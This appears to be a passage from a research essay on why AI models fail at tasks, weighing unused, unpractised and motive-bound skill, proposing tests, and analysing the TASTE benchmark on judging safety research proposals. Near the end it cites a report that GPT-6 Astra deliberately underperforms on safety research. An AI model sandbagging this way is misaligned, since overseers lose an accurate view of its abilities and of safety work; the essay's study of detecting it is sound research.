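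Critics dispute what follows from this. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the link between length and scatter could come from the questions rather than the models. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a share of error is weak evidence of whether a model pursues goals, since by this measure a model with almost no error can be highly incoherent and a rock is perfectly coherent. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the Hot Mess paper, replied by revising the accompanying blog post to say throughout that the measure is the share of error due to variance, regardless of total error.

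The measure doesn't separate "will not" from "cannot" either. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital is consistently wrong out of ignorance, not because it has a wrong goal. An erratic model may lack a skill, or it may choose to use the skill only some of the time. If it succeeds too often for luck to explain, that is some evidence that it has the skill. Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards in their tasks matched what the designers wanted. They expect bias to dominate where rewards are badly specified, which is where misaligned motives are most likely to form.

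### Three tests

A researcher who wants to know why a model fails can change its situation, train it a little more, or go back to the pre-RL checkpoint and train it again with a different disposition. The results should differ depending on which of the three explanations is correct.

| Test | Unused skill | Unpractised skill | Motive-bound skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions or incentives | Success rises at once | The model tries more often but still does badly | Success rises only if the change evokes the right motive |
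| Train briefly | Success rises after very little training | Success rises gradually with practice | Success may rise under the new motive as well |
| Retrain with a different disposition | The original model already does as well when it tries | The retrained model gains a skill the original lacks | Each version does best under the motive it trained with |

Changing the instructions is the easiest test to run, and it mainly detects unused skill. Shao and colleagues' Python opening for Qwen was a test of this kind. But a prompt like "Reproduce the failure first" gives the coding model advice as well as getting it to try, so an improvement might come from the advice. A prompt that brings no improvement is even harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, treat the promised incentive as false or give it no weight. Zhou and Ackerman's models, for example, responded to a direct request for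 effort but not to a promised outcome.

Brief training can bring out a skill that prompting cannot, but it can also teach the skill. In the practice example, a model with full skill succeeds 90% of the time as soon as it uses the new method. Suppose the researcher makes a model with no practice use the method in every attempt.

| Practice attempts | Success, ordinary skill | Success, skill that needs ten times the practice |
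|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 27% | 21% |
| 400 | 81% | 33% |

After 400 attempts at the ordinary skill, the beginner looks much like a model that already had the skill. After 20 attempts, or with the harder skill, the difference is obvious. The researcher should therefore record the success rate from the first few attempts onwards and compare its curve with one from a model known to lack the skill. The second copy from the practice example, which starts this test at 55%, would reach about 85% after 400 more attempts.

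Brief training can also fail to reveal a skill that the model has. If the model uses a method once in 10,000 attempts, a short run of reinforcement learning will probably never reward it. Training the model to imitate a few examples avoids this problem, but the model may learn the method from those examples.

Of the three, only retraining can show that a past disposition caused a present lack of skill. A researcher testing for an unpractised skill would use the design that separates habit from knowledge, in which two copies of the pre-RL checkpoint differ only in their habits. Højmark and colleagues used the same principle when they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

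This test can mislead if the training that changes the habit also changes what the model knows, or if the researcher runs too few random seeds to rule out chance. A positive result also may not prove that the original model practiced too little, because extra practice makes up for many deficits. A copy that tries a method more often might learn it even if the original tried it a normal amount and struggled for another reason. Saved rollouts from the original run would help because they show how often the model tried the method. If the developer kept neither the rollouts nor the checkpoint, the cause may be impossible to establish.

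To test for a motive-bound skill, the researcher would train the two copies with different motives, then test each copy under both motives. If a copy that learned to debug for the grader's approval did equally well when it was only trying to help a user, the skill would not depend on the motive. This explanation is the hardest of the three to confirm because the test requires a reliable way to evoke each motive.

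### Models' weak judgement of research proposals

Current models do well at many research tasks but have trouble judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model had to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Fable 5 did best of the models they tested, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and they estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

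All the other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Those two were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability did not guarantee good agreement. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so a score slightly below chance may be luck.

These results could reflect any of the explanations above. A low score doesn't imply a motive, because ordinary inability would be enough to explain it. Research judgement can't be checked automatically, so whatever a model was inclined to try, it may have had few rewarded attempts because its developers had no good way to score them.

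Baig and colleagues have already changed the models' situation in several ways. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs of proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others, and models often used them to pick up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

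The clearest sign of unused skill was that models judged pairs of proposals more accurately when the question both proposals answered was hidden. Another model had written each proposal in response to a question, such as why a defence that tests well fails against new attacks. The judging models saw the researchers' instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

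Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall score come from the same set-up, its accuracy on the 18 shared-question pairs was about

$$\frac{0.60 \cdot 92 - 0.69 \cdot 74}{18} \approx 0.23$$

or four pairs out of 18. A model with no idea which proposal was better would get about nine right. A score this low suggests that Fable 5 was consistently judging something else, probably how well each proposal answered the question. It may therefore have had some judgement that a habit of following the prompt overrode. Eighteen pairs are few, though, and the habit can't explain why most other models were near chance overall.

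The labels may also be part of the problem. They come from ten researchers, whose first judgements agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and filtering for confident, clear preferences raised agreement to 77%. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. On this view, neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Another reader suggested letting models debate, as the researchers had.

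Two other benchmarks help locate the weakness. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they chose experiments to solve it, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempts to reach the same result. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had models propose research from the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Models therefore seem to choose well when each experiment gives them feedback, and less well when they have to judge an idea in advance. A lack of practice could explain this, but the results don't show whether the model's habits or its developers' choice of tasks limited that practice.

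Deliberate underperformance is also possible, since *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. TASTE scores alone can't show whether a model is underperforming deliberately.

The natural next test would be to train a model briefly on some of the 135 proposals for which Baig and colleagues collected ratings, then test it on proposals that answer other questions and were rated by other people. If a few dozen examples brought the model close to 77%, it probably had the judgement already and had been applying the wrong standard. Slow improvement would suggest that it still had to learn the skill. The separate raters matter because the model could otherwise improve by learning individual researchers' tastes.

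A retraining experiment would need a task that rewards judgement, such as predicting which of two proposed experiments gave the more useful result, using experiments that people have since carried out. Two copies of a pre-RL checkpoint would train on this task, one that tends to weigh a proposal's importance and chances of success and one that tends to check how well it fits the request. If the first copy improved more than the second at judging proposals, even when both followed the same instructions, the starting habit would have affected the skill. If both improved equally, the more likely explanation for today's scores would be that developers had not trained models on such tasks. The 92 pairs in TASTE are too few for this comparison. Two models that score around 60% would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and detecting a 5-point difference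 would take at least 740 pairs.
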